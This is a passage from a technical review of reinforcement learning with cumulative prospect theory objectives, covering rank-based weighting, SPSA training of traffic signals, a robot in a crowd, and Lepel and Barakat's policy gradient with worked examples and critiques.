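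In a video game or a trading system, the rewards remain available while the policy is in use. In robotics they may come from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that exists only in the laboratory. A pain-treatment program of this kind would need patients to keep reporting their pain for as long as it was in use, and a broken sensor could disable the policy even if the program still observed the rest of the state perfectly. The problem disappears if every route to a given state brings the same total reward, as in a deterministic environment where only one route leads to each state. It also disappears if the only rewards come at the end.

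Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. Simply substituting predictions for real rewards can give worse results, as the two-step example shows. The first reward is +1 or −1, so a model trained to predict the average predicts a total of 0. At that total, the best choice for a policy trained on real rewards is to play safe, which has a utility of 0, while betting has an expected utility of −0.63. But the true total at that point is +1 or −1, and always playing safe has an expected utility of −0.63. A learner trained without seeing the first reward would always bet, for an expected utility of −0.44.

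For this reason, Vamplew and Foale recommend that designers who expect to lose access to the rewards after training also use the reward model during training, so that the learner can find the policy that works best with the information it will have. In their example, the utility is the smaller of the total rewards for two objectives. A policy that observes the rewards always gets a utility of 4, but the same policy averages 2 when it uses predicted rewards. A learner trained on the predictions can choose a different route that always gets 3.

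## Weighting the frequencies of sampled trajectories: a traffic-signal study

A running total of rewards is not enough for probability weighting, because the weight of a return depends on its rank among all the returns the policy might produce. In 2016, Prashanth and colleagues published the first combination of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with reinforcement learning. Their method, which uses no Bellman equation, runs many complete episodes, estimates the policy's CPT value from the returns, and adjusts the policy to raise the estimate. Later researchers found better ways to adjust the policy but still weighted sampled returns by rank.

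### Decision weights from sorted returns

The method uses the cumulative weights of the 1992 theory, with shares of sampled episodes in place of the unknown probabilities. Suppose it has run $n$ episodes and sorted their returns from the lowest, $X_{[1]}$, to the highest, $X_{[n]}$. The weight of each return is then a difference of the weighting function at neighboring ranks, counted from the best return for gains and from the worst for losses:

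$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u^+(X_{[i]})\left[w_+\!\left(\tfrac{n+1-i}{n}\right) - w_+\!\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right)\right] - \sum_{i=1}^{n} u^-(X_{[i]})\left[w_-\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) - w_-\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)\right].$$

This example uses four episodes with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 10, a reference point of 0, linear utility and the 1992 weighting parameter for gains, 0.61.

| Return | Share doing at least this well | $w_+$ of that share | Decision weight |
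|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The value is $0.15 \times 1 + 0.13 \times 2 + 0.29 \times 10 \approx 3.31$, which is close to the mean of 3.25 only because the extra weight on the best return roughly cancels the extra weight on the worst. With returns of 0, 8, 9 and 10, the same weights give 5.26 against a mean of 6.75, because the one bad episode gets much more than a quarter of the weight.

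The formula to implement is the one in the 2018 journal version by Jie, L.A. and colleagues, *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*. An early version by Prashanth and colleagues shifts the ranks for gains by one place, which leaves out the best return and gives 0.71 in the first example. The error becomes negligible in large samples if the returns are bounded.

### Splitting a trajectory in two

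Applying the weighting function to each trajectory's own frequency, as the 1979 theory does with outcomes, would be simpler, but the value would then depend on how finely the simulator distinguishes trajectories. Each of the four returns would have a weight of $w_+(0.25) = 0.29$, for a total value of 3.78. If the simulator starts to record which of two identical lanes a car used, the trajectory that returns 10 becomes two trajectories, each with a frequency of one eighth. Since $w_+(0.125) = 0.21$, the two together weigh 0.42 instead of 0.29, and the value rises to 5.03, although the policy and its returns have not changed. With rank-based weights, the two shares of the split trajectory get $w_+(0.25) - w_+(0.125)$ and $w_+(0.125) - w_+(0)$. These add up to $w_+(0.25)$, so the value stays at 3.31.

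The 1979 theory's remedy is that people first merge branches that lead to the same outcome, as Fennema and Wakker (1997) describe in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*. But merging helps only when outcomes are exactly equal. If one lane returned 10 and the other 10.001, the value would jump to 5.03 again.

When every return is different, as in most long episodes, the simple formula also fails to emphasize rare kinds of outcome as it was meant to, because all $n$ returns have the same frequency. The balance between gains and losses also depends on the number of episodes, because the two weighting functions have different exponents. With 1,000 episodes, the formula inflates gains more than 14-fold but losses only 8.4-fold, which reduces the effective loss factor from 2.25 to 1.31. With a million episodes the factor falls to about 0.75, so losses would count for less than gains.

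People's choices do change when a description splits one outcome into several. In *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) had students choose between two urns of 100 tickets. One held 90 tickets for \$96, 5 for \$14 and 5 for \$12, and the other held 85 for \$96, 5 for \$90 and 10 for \$12. The first urn dominates the second, but most students chose the second, even when bar charts displayed the odds. Earlier studies had found that the preference reverses when the description splits the 90 tickets into 85 and 5, and the 10 into 5 and 5. Rank-based weights cannot reproduce this reversal, but a designer has good reason to keep it out of an objective, because it would make the best policy depend on how finely a simulator labels its trajectories.

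### How many episodes an estimate needs

Because the weighting function is curved, small samples give biased estimates. For example, a 5% chance of 100 has a CPT value of 13.2 with linear utility. An estimate from a single episode gives its return a weight of 1, so single-episode estimates average 5, the ordinary expected value. Ten-episode estimates average 8.2. Averaging a thousand of them would still give about 8.2, so reducing the bias requires more episodes per estimate.

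How quickly the error shrinks depends on how steep the weighting function is. If its slope never exceeds some limit (a Lipschitz condition), an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as for an ordinary average. The 1992 function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1 and satisfies only the weaker Hölder condition,

$$|w(p) - w(q)| \le H\,|p - q|^{h}, \qquad 0 < h \le 1.$$

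The bound that Prashanth and colleagues prove then grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2/h}$. The 1992 function behaves like $p^{0.61}$ near zero for gains, so $h = 0.61$ and the exponent $2/h$ is about 3.3. Halving the error would take nearly ten times as many episodes, rather than four times.

The proof has two steps. First, with $n$ independent samples, the chance that any sample share is off by more than $d$ is at most $2e^{-2nd^2}$, whatever the distribution. Second, an error of $d$ in a share causes an error of at most $Hd^h$ in its weight, and of at most $HMd^h$ in the value of the gains if no utility exceeds $M$. To keep the error in value within $\varepsilon$, $d$ must be at most $(\varepsilon/HM)^{1/h}$, and $n$ has to grow as $1/d^2$.

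Jie and colleagues add that no estimator can improve on this rate for Hölder functions in general. Their proof, however, uses a function that is steepest at a probability of one half, where sample shares vary the most, whereas the 1992 function is steep only near 0 and 1, where they vary little. Near zero, a share has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$ and the function has a slope of about $\eta p^{\eta - 1}$. Their product, about $\eta p^{\eta - 1/2}/\sqrt{n}$, is the error in the weight. It stays small as $p$ shrinks if $\eta$ is above one half, as both median parameters are. For bounded returns, the general bound therefore overstates the number of samples needed for the 1992 function, and the ordinary $1/\varepsilon^2$ should apply.

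Unbounded returns are a bigger problem, because the CPT value can be infinite even when the mean is finite. For example, if the chance of a return exceeding $z$ is $1/z^2$ for every $z$ above 1, the mean is 2, but the CPT value with $w(p) = p^{1/3}$ is infinite.

Prashanth and colleagues also defend probability weighting as protection against errors in a model. In their example, one stock is certain to gain 11 and another gains 10,000 with probability 0.001. The certain gain has the higher expected value, but a small correction to the probability, from 0.001 to 0.002, reverses the choice. With probability weighting and linear utility, the risky stock already scores about 145 at 0.001, so the correction doesn't change the choice. But weighting only moves the reversal to a probability of about 1 in 70,000, which is much harder to estimate.

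### Changing every parameter at once

Improving a policy requires an estimate of how the CPT value changes with the policy's parameters $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_d$. Varying the parameters one at a time would take two batches of episodes for each. Prashanth and colleagues instead use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall published in 1992. It varies all the parameters at once, so it requires only two batches in total.

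The computer tosses a coin for each parameter to set $\Delta_i$ to +1 or −1. It runs one batch of episodes with the parameters $\theta + \delta\Delta$ and another with $\theta - \delta\Delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number, and estimates the CPT value of each batch from its sorted returns. With $\hat{C}_+$ and $\hat{C}_-$ as the two estimates, the estimated slope for parameter $i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\hat{C}_+ - \hat{C}_-}{2\delta\Delta_i}.$$

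Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction of its estimated slope, within a permitted range.

For example, if the true slopes of two parameters are 3 and 1, both estimates are 4 when the coins agree, and the estimates are 2 and −2 when they disagree. The estimates average to the correct values, 3 and 1, but the second parameter moves in the wrong direction half the time. With more parameters, all the other slopes add noise to each estimate. This is why the method works poorly for large policies, and why Lepel and Barakat later replaced it with a policy gradient.

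The perturbation $\delta$ has to shrink as learning goes on, or the slopes will be inaccurate. But dividing by a smaller $\delta$ magnifies any error in the two estimates, including the bias from small samples, so the batches must grow. If $\delta$ shrinks as $k^{-c}$ over the iterations $k$ and the batch size grows as $k^{\nu}$, the bias vanishes when $c < \nu h/2$. (This inequality is reversed in both the early version and the journal version.) The experiments used $c = 0.101$. With $h = 0.61$, $\nu$ must be above 0.33, so by iteration 200 each batch should be about six times its original size.

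Under these conditions the parameters converge to a point where no small change within the permitted range raises the CPT value. This point may be only a local optimum, and the theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. Jie and colleagues also describe a method that finds the global optimum in the limit. It draws many parameter settings from a probability distribution, estimates the CPT value of each, and shifts the distribution toward the best ones until it concentrates on a single setting. They did not use this method in their traffic test.

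### Trained traffic lights and fixed timers

In the study, a program controlled the traffic signals in a simulated road network. It observed the length of the queue in each lane, the time since each light had turned red, and the vehicles' delays. It then chose which compatible set of lights to turn green.

Prashanth and colleagues treated a trip along each route as a gamble over delays. They first measured the delays on each route under fixed-time signals, which change on a preset schedule, and used these as the reference points. A shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. If $X_i$ is the time a traveler on route $i$ saves relative to the reference point and $\mu_i$ is the share of travelers who use that route, the objective was

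$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \mathbb{C}(X_i).$$

Each vehicle supplied one sample, so the program sorted the delays of different vehicles in the same simulation rather than the returns of separate episodes. The theory assumes independent samples, but vehicles in the same queue have similar delays. The simulations also had a fixed length, whereas the convergence theorem requires the number of samples to grow.

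The researchers trained three programs by perturbation. The first minimized the average delay, the second maximized expected utility with the 1992 utility function and unweighted probabilities, and the third maximized the full CPT value. Training took 200 iterations, each with two simulations of 500 steps. They then fixed the policies and ran each in 100 new simulations of 1,000 steps. The ranges in the table come from the histograms in Prashanth and colleagues' presentation of the work.

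| Signals | Approximate CPT values in the test runs |
|---|---|
| Trained on average delay | −336 to −156 |
| Trained on expected utility | −188 to −76 |
| Trained on CPT value | −43 to 47 |
| Fixed-time | −46.14 |

Fixed-time signals have a value of −46.14, even though their own delays are the reference points, because delays vary from one traveler to the next and loss aversion penalizes variation. With the 1992 parameters, an even chance of arriving 10 minutes early or 10 minutes late has a CPT value of −4.6.

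The ranking is weak evidence for the objective, because the test measured success by the quantity that only the third program was trained to maximize. A conference reviewer of Prashanth and colleagues' paper made this point and called the result unsurprising. It is more surprising that fixed-time signals beat two of the three trained programs. Signals trained to reduce delay might have cut the average but caused a few very long waits, or the training might have failed. The paper reports only CPT values for the test, so readers can't tell which happened.

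Prashanth and colleagues also did not ask travelers which signals they preferred. The parameters came from graduate students' median answers to questions about money. As future work, they listed an online experiment to validate the approach with people.

Another reviewer asked whether a designer should use the parameters of an average population or those of the particular user, and knew of at least one earlier attempt to use prospect theory that had remained unpublished because this question was unresolved. The reviewer also asked what justified applying the theory to the total reward, when a policy produces a sequence of rewards and people may care about their order. The traffic test partly avoids this second question because a traveler experiences one delay per trip, but the question would be unavoidable in a course of pain treatment.

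### A smaller difference in the second test

Jie and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with more training, on a new network with a single intersection and 12 routes. They ran 500 iterations, and each simulation lasted 5,000 steps and yielded about 4,000 delays. They compared two programs and averaged the results over ten simulations.

| Trained on | Average delay | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
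| Average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
| CPT value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

The program trained on average delay now did almost as well on the CPT value as the program trained on that value, which suggests that most of the large gap in the first experiment had little to do with the difference between the objectives. On one route, the longest delays differed much more, at around 525 under the program trained on the average and around 155 under the one trained on the CPT value. Under the CPT-trained program, travelers waited 4% longer on average but avoided the worst delays.

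Many commuters might accept that exchange, but the experiment doesn't show that probability weighting is needed to produce it. The second test left out the program trained on expected utility, and the reference points and loss aversion alone might have produced the same behavior.

Jie and colleagues also use an artificial example to argue that maximizing the average does not necessarily maximize the CPT value. A designer can choose among several normal distributions, including one with a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 2 and another with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 6. The first has the highest mean of all the options, but the second has the higher CPT value, 2.65 against 2.37. This result depends on a loss factor of 0.25, which makes losses count a quarter as much as gains. With the usual factor of 2.25, the second distribution has a negative CPT value and the first ranks higher.

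### A robot in a crowd

The traffic policies were simple formulas with few parameters, but perturbation is too noisy to train a large neural network from scratch. In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) therefore first trained a network in the ordinary way to maximize expected reward. Then they froze everything except the last layer, reset that layer to random values and retrained it by perturbation, averaging over several perturbations before each update. The last layer had about 17,000 of the network's 1.7 million parameters. This approach assumes that features learned for expected reward are also good enough for the new objective.

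In their simulation, a robot had to cross a space with 10 pedestrians who could not see it. It gained up to 1 point for progress toward its goal and lost 0.02 points per time step. A collision ended the episode, so the robot could gain no more points for progress, but there was no other penalty. For comparison, the researchers retrained the last layer on the average reward and on CVaR for the worst 25% of outcomes. They tested each version in 5,000 episodes.

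| Last layer trained on | Mean reward | Worst 1% at or below | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| Average reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| Prospect theory | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |

The robot trained on prospect theory moved a little more slowly and got farther before colliding. It also had a higher mean reward than the robot trained to maximize the mean, so training had not found the best last layer for the second robot's own objective. The differences in the table therefore partly reflect how well each objective guides a noisy search. With 11 to 15 pedestrians, prospect theory still gave the better mean and success rate, but its worst 1% of episodes fell to −0.123 or below, compared with −0.066 for the robot trained to maximize the mean.

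The objective also differed from the CPT value of the return because the reference point varied with the episode. It was 0.5 for a robot that made no progress and fell steadily to 0.2 for one that reached the goal. A robot that reaches the goal in 30 steps has a return of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, which is 0.2 above its reference point. One that runs into a pedestrian halfway, after 5 steps, also has a return of $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, but its reference point is 0.35, so its gain is only 0.05. The researchers chose this rule so that a quick collision would not look like an efficient trip. In effect, they gave the whole trajectory a utility and then applied rank-based weights. A policy with higher returns can therefore have a lower score, which cannot happen with the CPT value when the reference point is fixed.

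In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023), Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues moved further from prospect theory. They ranked all returns on one scale from worst to best and used a single weighting function instead of separate ones for gains and losses. In most experiments they also used the plain reward as the utility, which left out the reference point and loss aversion. They replaced perturbation with a gradient method that can train an entire network.

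They compared the 1992 version of prospect theory with other objectives, including a "pessimistic" one that gives more weight to bad returns and less to good ones. For four equally frequent returns, the pessimistic objective's weights from worst to best are 0.43, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.12. The worst return has the same weight as in the first example above, but the best has 0.12 instead of 0.29.

In simulated robot tasks with obstacles, the pessimistic weights led to more reward and fewer accidents than the prospect-theory objective. They also beat two standard algorithms in five of six environments, and a milder version did so in the sixth. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that emphasizing bad episodes keeps a program exploring and makes it work on whatever it currently does worst. If that is right, the weights are useful as a training technique whether or not they match anyone's preferences, and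 the extra weight people give to rare successes did not help.

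## A policy gradient for the prospect-theory value of the return

Unlike perturbation, a policy gradient uses what the designer knows about how each parameter changes the probability of each action. In a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, Lepel and Barakat derive a policy gradient for the CPT value of an episode's return. The result looks like an ordinary policy gradient, except for the number that multiplies each trajectory.

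### Deriving the gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $G$ for the return. The part of the CPT value that comes from gains is

$$J_+(\theta) = \int_0^\infty w_+\bigl(P_\theta(u^+(G) > z)\bigr)\,dz.$$

A small change in $\theta$ leaves the utility function alone and changes only the probability of exceeding each level $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J_+(\theta) = \int_0^\infty w_+'\bigl(P_\theta(u^+(G) > z)\bigr)\,\nabla P_\theta(u^+(G) > z)\,dz.$$

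The factor $w_+'$ appears because a small change in a probability changes its decision weight in proportion to the slope of $w_+$ at that point. Lepel and Barakat assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length, so there are finitely many trajectories. The integral is therefore a finite sum, and the chain rule applies to each term.

The program still needs a way to estimate $\nabla P_\theta$ from samples. The chance of exceeding $z$ is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that do so, and for each trajectory $\tau$ the score-function identity gives

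$$\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is whatever the policy observes before it chooses action $a_t$. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The program therefore needs no model of its environment.

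Now collect the terms by trajectory. A trajectory counts toward every level below its own utility, so its total multiplier is

$$\varphi_+(g) = \int_0^{u^+(g)} w_+'\bigl(P_\theta(u^+(G) > z)\bigr)\,dz,$$

where $g$ is its return. The same steps for losses give $\varphi_-$, and with $\varphi = \varphi_+ - \varphi_-$ the theorem is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\varphi(G) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr].$$

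If the weights equal the true probabilities, the slope is 1 everywhere and $\varphi(G)$ is the utility of the return. If utility is also linear, $\varphi(G)$ is the return, and the formula becomes REINFORCE, the policy gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

### The value of winning slightly more often

The multiplier $\varphi$ measures how much the CPT value would rise if a return became slightly more likely, so it depends on the current probability of every return. The table shows this for a gamble that pays either 100 or nothing, with linear utility and the 1992 weighting function for gains.

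| Chance of the prize | Decision weight | Marginal valuation of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 311 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 135 |
| 25% | 0.291 | 57 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 51 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 205 |

Under an additive objective the last column would be 100 in every row. At 25% the prize is still overweighted, meaning its decision weight exceeds its probability. But a win counts for only 57, because the curve is nearly flat there and a slightly better chance adds little weight. As a program improves from a 1% chance, the gradient therefore pushes it strongly at first, weakly through the middle of the range, and strongly again close to certainty. The multipliers change with every update to the policy, so the program has to keep re-estimating them.

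### The algorithm

In each round, the program runs $n$ episodes to estimate the distribution of returns and $m$ more to estimate the gradient. It computes the gain utilities of the first batch and sorts them as $Y_{(1)} \le \dots \le Y_{(n)}$, with $Y_{(0)} = 0$. For an episode in the second batch with gain utility $v$, let $k$ be the number of sorted values that do not exceed $v$. The estimated multiplier is

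$$\hat\varphi_+ = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_+'\!\left(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\right)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - Y_{(i)}\bigr) + w_+'\!\left(\tfrac{n-k}{n}\right)\bigl(v - Y_{(k)}\bigr).$$

Suppose the first batch returned 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a new episode returns 5. Three quarters of the first batch's returns exceed any level between 0 and 1, half exceed any level between 1 and 2, and a quarter exceed any level between 2 and 5. With linear utility, the multiplier is $0.73 \times 1 + 0.51 \times 1 + 0.57 \times 3 \approx 2.96$. The program does the same for losses, multiplies each episode's result by its sum of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, averages over the second batch and moves the parameters in that direction. The only addition to REINFORCE is the sorting, which takes little time. Lepel and Barakat's own code uses one batch for both purposes.

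A new episode that returned 12 would cause trouble. No episode in the first batch exceeded 10, so the last two units of the return call for the slope of the weighting function at a probability of 0, and the 1992 function is infinitely steep there. The theory therefore requires a smoothed function whose slope changes at a limited rate. One way to get it is to cut off both ends of the curve and stretch the rest:

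$$\tilde w(p) = \frac{w(q) - A}{B - A}, \qquad q = (1-p)\,\varepsilon + p\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the heights of the original curve at the two cuts, $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$.

This repair changes the preferences that the objective represents. The original weighting function for gains gives a 1-in-10,000 chance a weight of about 36 times its probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no chance gets a weight of more than about 3.6 times its probability. The smoothed curve may describe people no worse than the original, since nobody has good measurements of how people weight such small probabilities. But $\varepsilon$ largely determines how the objective treats rare accidents, which matters to a designer who chose prospect theory for that treatment.

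### What the method guarantees

With a smoothed function, bounded utilities and a smooth policy, batches whose sizes both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ are enough to estimate the gradient to within $\epsilon$, the same rate as for an ordinary average. The bound depends on the number of policy parameters only through its logarithm, whereas perturbation estimates get noisier as more parameters are changed at once.

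Lepel and Barakat also bound the number of episodes needed to train a policy to near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Finding a policy whose gradient has length at most $\epsilon$ takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, each using a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The total is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 16 times as many episodes. The standard bound for REINFORCE has the same order.

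Exact convergence requires batches that grow without limit, because small batches give biased estimates of the ranks. The first version of the paper claimed convergence without growing batches, and the revision corrects this.

A stationary point may be a poor local optimum, or a saddle point where moving in some direction would still improve the objective. This problem arose in the traffic experiment in the paper's appendix, where a car had to cross a small city grid whose central roads were faster but prone to delays. The probability weights strongly emphasized bad outcomes. The best route under unweighted probabilities was also a local optimum for the weighted objective, and the program tended to get stuck on it. Lepel and Barakat had to add a bonus for trying varied actions and, on the larger grid, start with ordinary training.

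The method also takes the utility function, the reference point and the weights as given. Lepel and Barakat suggest getting them from experts, surveys or behavioral studies, and use pain treatment as an example. They point out that a drop in pain from 7 to 5 means something different to a patient whose reference level is 5 than to one whose reference level is 3. But their objective compares the total over a whole course of treatment with a single reference point, so it can't represent a patient who compares each day's pain with a usual level.

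The theorem covers only episodes of fixed length. The paper conjectures that a similar result holds for discounted problems without a fixed end, and expects problems that use the long-run average reward to be harder.

### A policy that has to toss a coin

Prashanth and colleagues had already named the search for a randomized policy as one of the challenges of combining CPT with reinforcement learning. Lepel and Barakat prove that randomizing can be necessary with an example that has only one decision. The safe action pays 1, and the risky action pays 1.5 or 0 with equal chances. Utility is linear, and the weighting function puts half of all the weight on the best tenth of outcomes:

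$$w_+(p) = \begin{cases} 5p & \text{if } p \le 0.1 \\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac59\,(p - 0.1) & \text{if } p > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

If the program takes the risky action with probability $q$, it gets at least 1 with probability $1 - q/2$ and 1.5 with probability $q/2$. The CPT value is therefore

$$\mathbb{C}(q) = w_+\!\left(1 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\, w_+\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right).$$

Always playing safe scores 1, and always taking the risk scores $1.5 \times w_+(0.5) \approx 1.08$. Taking the risk 20% of the time scores $w_+(0.9) + 0.5 \times w_+(0.1) \approx 0.94 + 0.25 = 1.19$, so neither deterministic policy is optimal.

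The marginal valuations show why learning settles at 20%. Below that point, the chance of winning 1.5 is under 10%, where the curve is steep. A return of 1 then counts for 0.56 and a return of 1.5 for 3.06, so the risky action is worth 1.53 on average and the program takes it more often. Above 20%, the chance of winning is over 10%, where the curve is flat. A return of 1.5 then counts for only 0.83, so the risky action averages 0.42 and the program takes it less often.

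The weighting function in this proof is extreme, but the 1992 function can also favor randomizing. With linear utility again, a sure 1 scores 1 and a 5% chance of 10 scores 1.32, while choosing the gamble with 90% probability scores 1.35. The improvement is small, and a designer might reasonably give it up for a policy that is easier to predict.

The coin toss also has to be binding. In the first example, once the coin has come up "safe", the gamble still has a higher CPT value (1.08) than the sure 1. If the program can toss again or ignore the result, it therefore ends up always taking the risk and scores 1.08 instead of 1.19.

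Lepel and Barakat trained a program on the first example with various batch sizes, running each a hundred times. The learned policy approached the optimum as the batches grew, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. With small batches, the policy took the risk too often.

Probability weighting, too, can make memory necessary, even with exponential utility, which normally lets a program ignore the rewards it has already collected. In another of their examples, the program first receives 0 or 1 with equal chances, then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Utility is $1 - e^{-x/2}$, and the weighting function is the one above. The best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and has a CPT value of 0.616. A policy that gambles 40% of the time after receiving 1, and never after receiving 0, reaches 0.625. Only a gamble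 after a 1 can produce the highest total, 3, which gets extra weight, whereas a gamble after a 0 mainly risks the worst total. The policy needs to remember only the running total and the time, because these are enough to reproduce any distribution of returns that a policy with full memory can achieve.

### Gains and losses with the signs flipped

The paper's main illustration is a pair of bandits, which are problems with a single choice and no later states. In one, the program chooses between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In the other, it chooses between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. Lepel and Barakat trained three programs on each bandit. One maximized the average reward, one a risk-averse exponential utility, and one the CPT value with an exponent of 0.6 and a loss factor of 2.5.

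The program trained to maximize the average return gambled when offered gains and took the sure loss. The program trained with exponential utility chose the sure option both times. Only the CPT program took the sure gain and gambled when facing a loss. This is the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses. Lepel and Barakat conclude that expected utility cannot produce both choices with one set of parameters.

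A hand calculation contradicts this. The table gives the values of the options under four objectives, all with a reference point of 0.

| Objective | Sure 2 | Even chance of 5 | Sure −2 | Even chance of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2.00 | 2.50 | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| Exponent 0.6, loss factor 2.5, true probabilities | 1.52 | 1.31 | −3.79 | −3.28 |
| 1992 utility, true probabilities | 1.84 | 2.06 | −4.14 | −4.64 |
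| 1992 utility and weights | 1.84 | 1.73 | −4.14 | −4.21 |

The second row is an expected utility, and it already favors the sure gain and the risky loss, so an S-shaped utility function is enough to produce the reversal without probability weighting. The paper describes a weighting curve that underweights a probability of one half, but if the coefficients it lists are pairs of slope and intercept, they leave every probability unchanged.

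The last row shows a more surprising result: with the full set of median parameters from 1992, the program chooses the safe action in both bandits. The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve too straight to outweigh the extra 0.5 that the gamble loses on average. The experiment shows that the algorithm finds the better action under a given objective, but not that prospect theory with standard parameters produces the reflection effect in these two problems.

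In problems with more than one step, even an additive objective can produce the reversal. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies a program that maximizes the ordinary discounted sum but must stop forever if its position falls to zero. In one growing environment, the safe action adds 1, and the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action adds 5.1 on average, yet the best policy takes the safe action whenever the position is below 30, because a single loss would stop the program for good.

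In a shrinking environment, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, an average loss of 18. The best policy takes the risky action in the 16 positions nearest to failure, because only a win can postpone failure there. The program also appears loss averse, since far from failure in the growing environment, a fall of 30 lowers its expected future reward 2.23 times as much as a rise of 24 increases it.

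This mechanism means that someone who sees a program or a person play safe with gains and gamble with losses can't infer an S-shaped utility function without first checking what happens after a bad result. Chen doesn't claim that the mechanism explains human behavior, and it can't operate in the bandits because they have no later states.

### A jackpot in a grid

Another experiment tests probability weighting more directly because it includes a rare event. The program crosses a five-by-five grid toward a goal with a reward of 50,000. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −10, and two cells give −1,000. A third cell gives 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and −1,000 otherwise. The program trained on the CPT value headed for this third cell more often than one trained on an exponential utility, and Lepel and Barakat attribute this partly to the overweighting of the 1% chance.

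However, these results do not separate the effect of probability weighting from other causes. The jackpot cell pays $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 9{,}010$ on average, so a program that maximized the average would also enter it, as would one that used the same S-shaped utility with the true probabilities. The comparison program was also a weak baseline. Its exponential utility, with a rate of 0.1, is flat at returns in the tens of thousands, so its objective gives practically the same score to reaching the goal with or without the jackpot.

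A jackpot of 80,000 would make a cleaner test, because only the program that used probability weights would enter the cell. Entering the cell would lose 190 on average. With the experiment's exponent of 0.6, reaching the goal without entering it has a utility of about 659, while entering it on the way has an expected utility of about 657 with the true probabilities. The paper's coefficients give a 1% chance a weight of 4%, which raises the value of entering to about 672.

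### Larger grids, batteries and bitcoin

The comparison with perturbation supports the main practical claim for the new method. Both methods trained policies on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 cells, with a separate set of action probabilities for each cell. Every exit had the same average reward but a different level of risk, and the reward at the center exit was certain. Over ten runs at each size, perturbation did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient continued to perform well. Lepel and Barakat tuned both methods' step sizes and ask readers to focus on the trend rather than the scores on any one grid. The largest grid has only 81 cells, but the trend is what the theory predicts.

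The effect of the weights is clearest in the example of a household with solar panels and a battery. The program decided how much electricity to buy or sell over 24 hours at real market prices, which peaked around four in the afternoon. With extra weight on bad outcomes, it kept more charge in the battery for the night. With extra weight on good outcomes, it sold aggressively at the peak and sometimes had to buy electricity back later. Each policy was tested in 10,000 runs. As a designer would hope, the cautious policy's bad days were the least bad, the bold policy's good days were the best, and the policy trained on unweighted probabilities had the highest average.

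The trading runs are less informative. Using data from 2018 to 2022, the program could bet on a rise or fall in the price of bitcoin, or stay out of the market. Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point and the exponent and found that lowering either gave higher CPT values. Both effects would appear even if the program's trades never changed. A lower reference point turns the same result into a larger gain, and a lower exponent increases the utility of any gain smaller than 1. For example, a gain of 0.1 has a utility of 0.13 with an exponent of 0.88 and 0.32 with an exponent of 0.5. The published curves don't show whether the trades improved.

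### Distortion risk measures

Finance and insurance have long used a simpler family of scores, the distortion risk measures, which reweight outcomes by rank without a reference point or a curved utility. Each one has a single weighting function $h$, rising from 0 to 1, for all outcomes from best to worst:

$$\rho_h(X) = \int_0^\infty h\bigl(P(X > x)\bigr)\,dx - \int_{-\infty}^0 \bigl[1 - h\bigl(P(X > x)\bigr)\bigr]\,dx.$$

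This is a CPT value with linear utility, a reference point of 0, $w_+ = h$ and

$$w_-(p) = 1 - h(1 - p).$$

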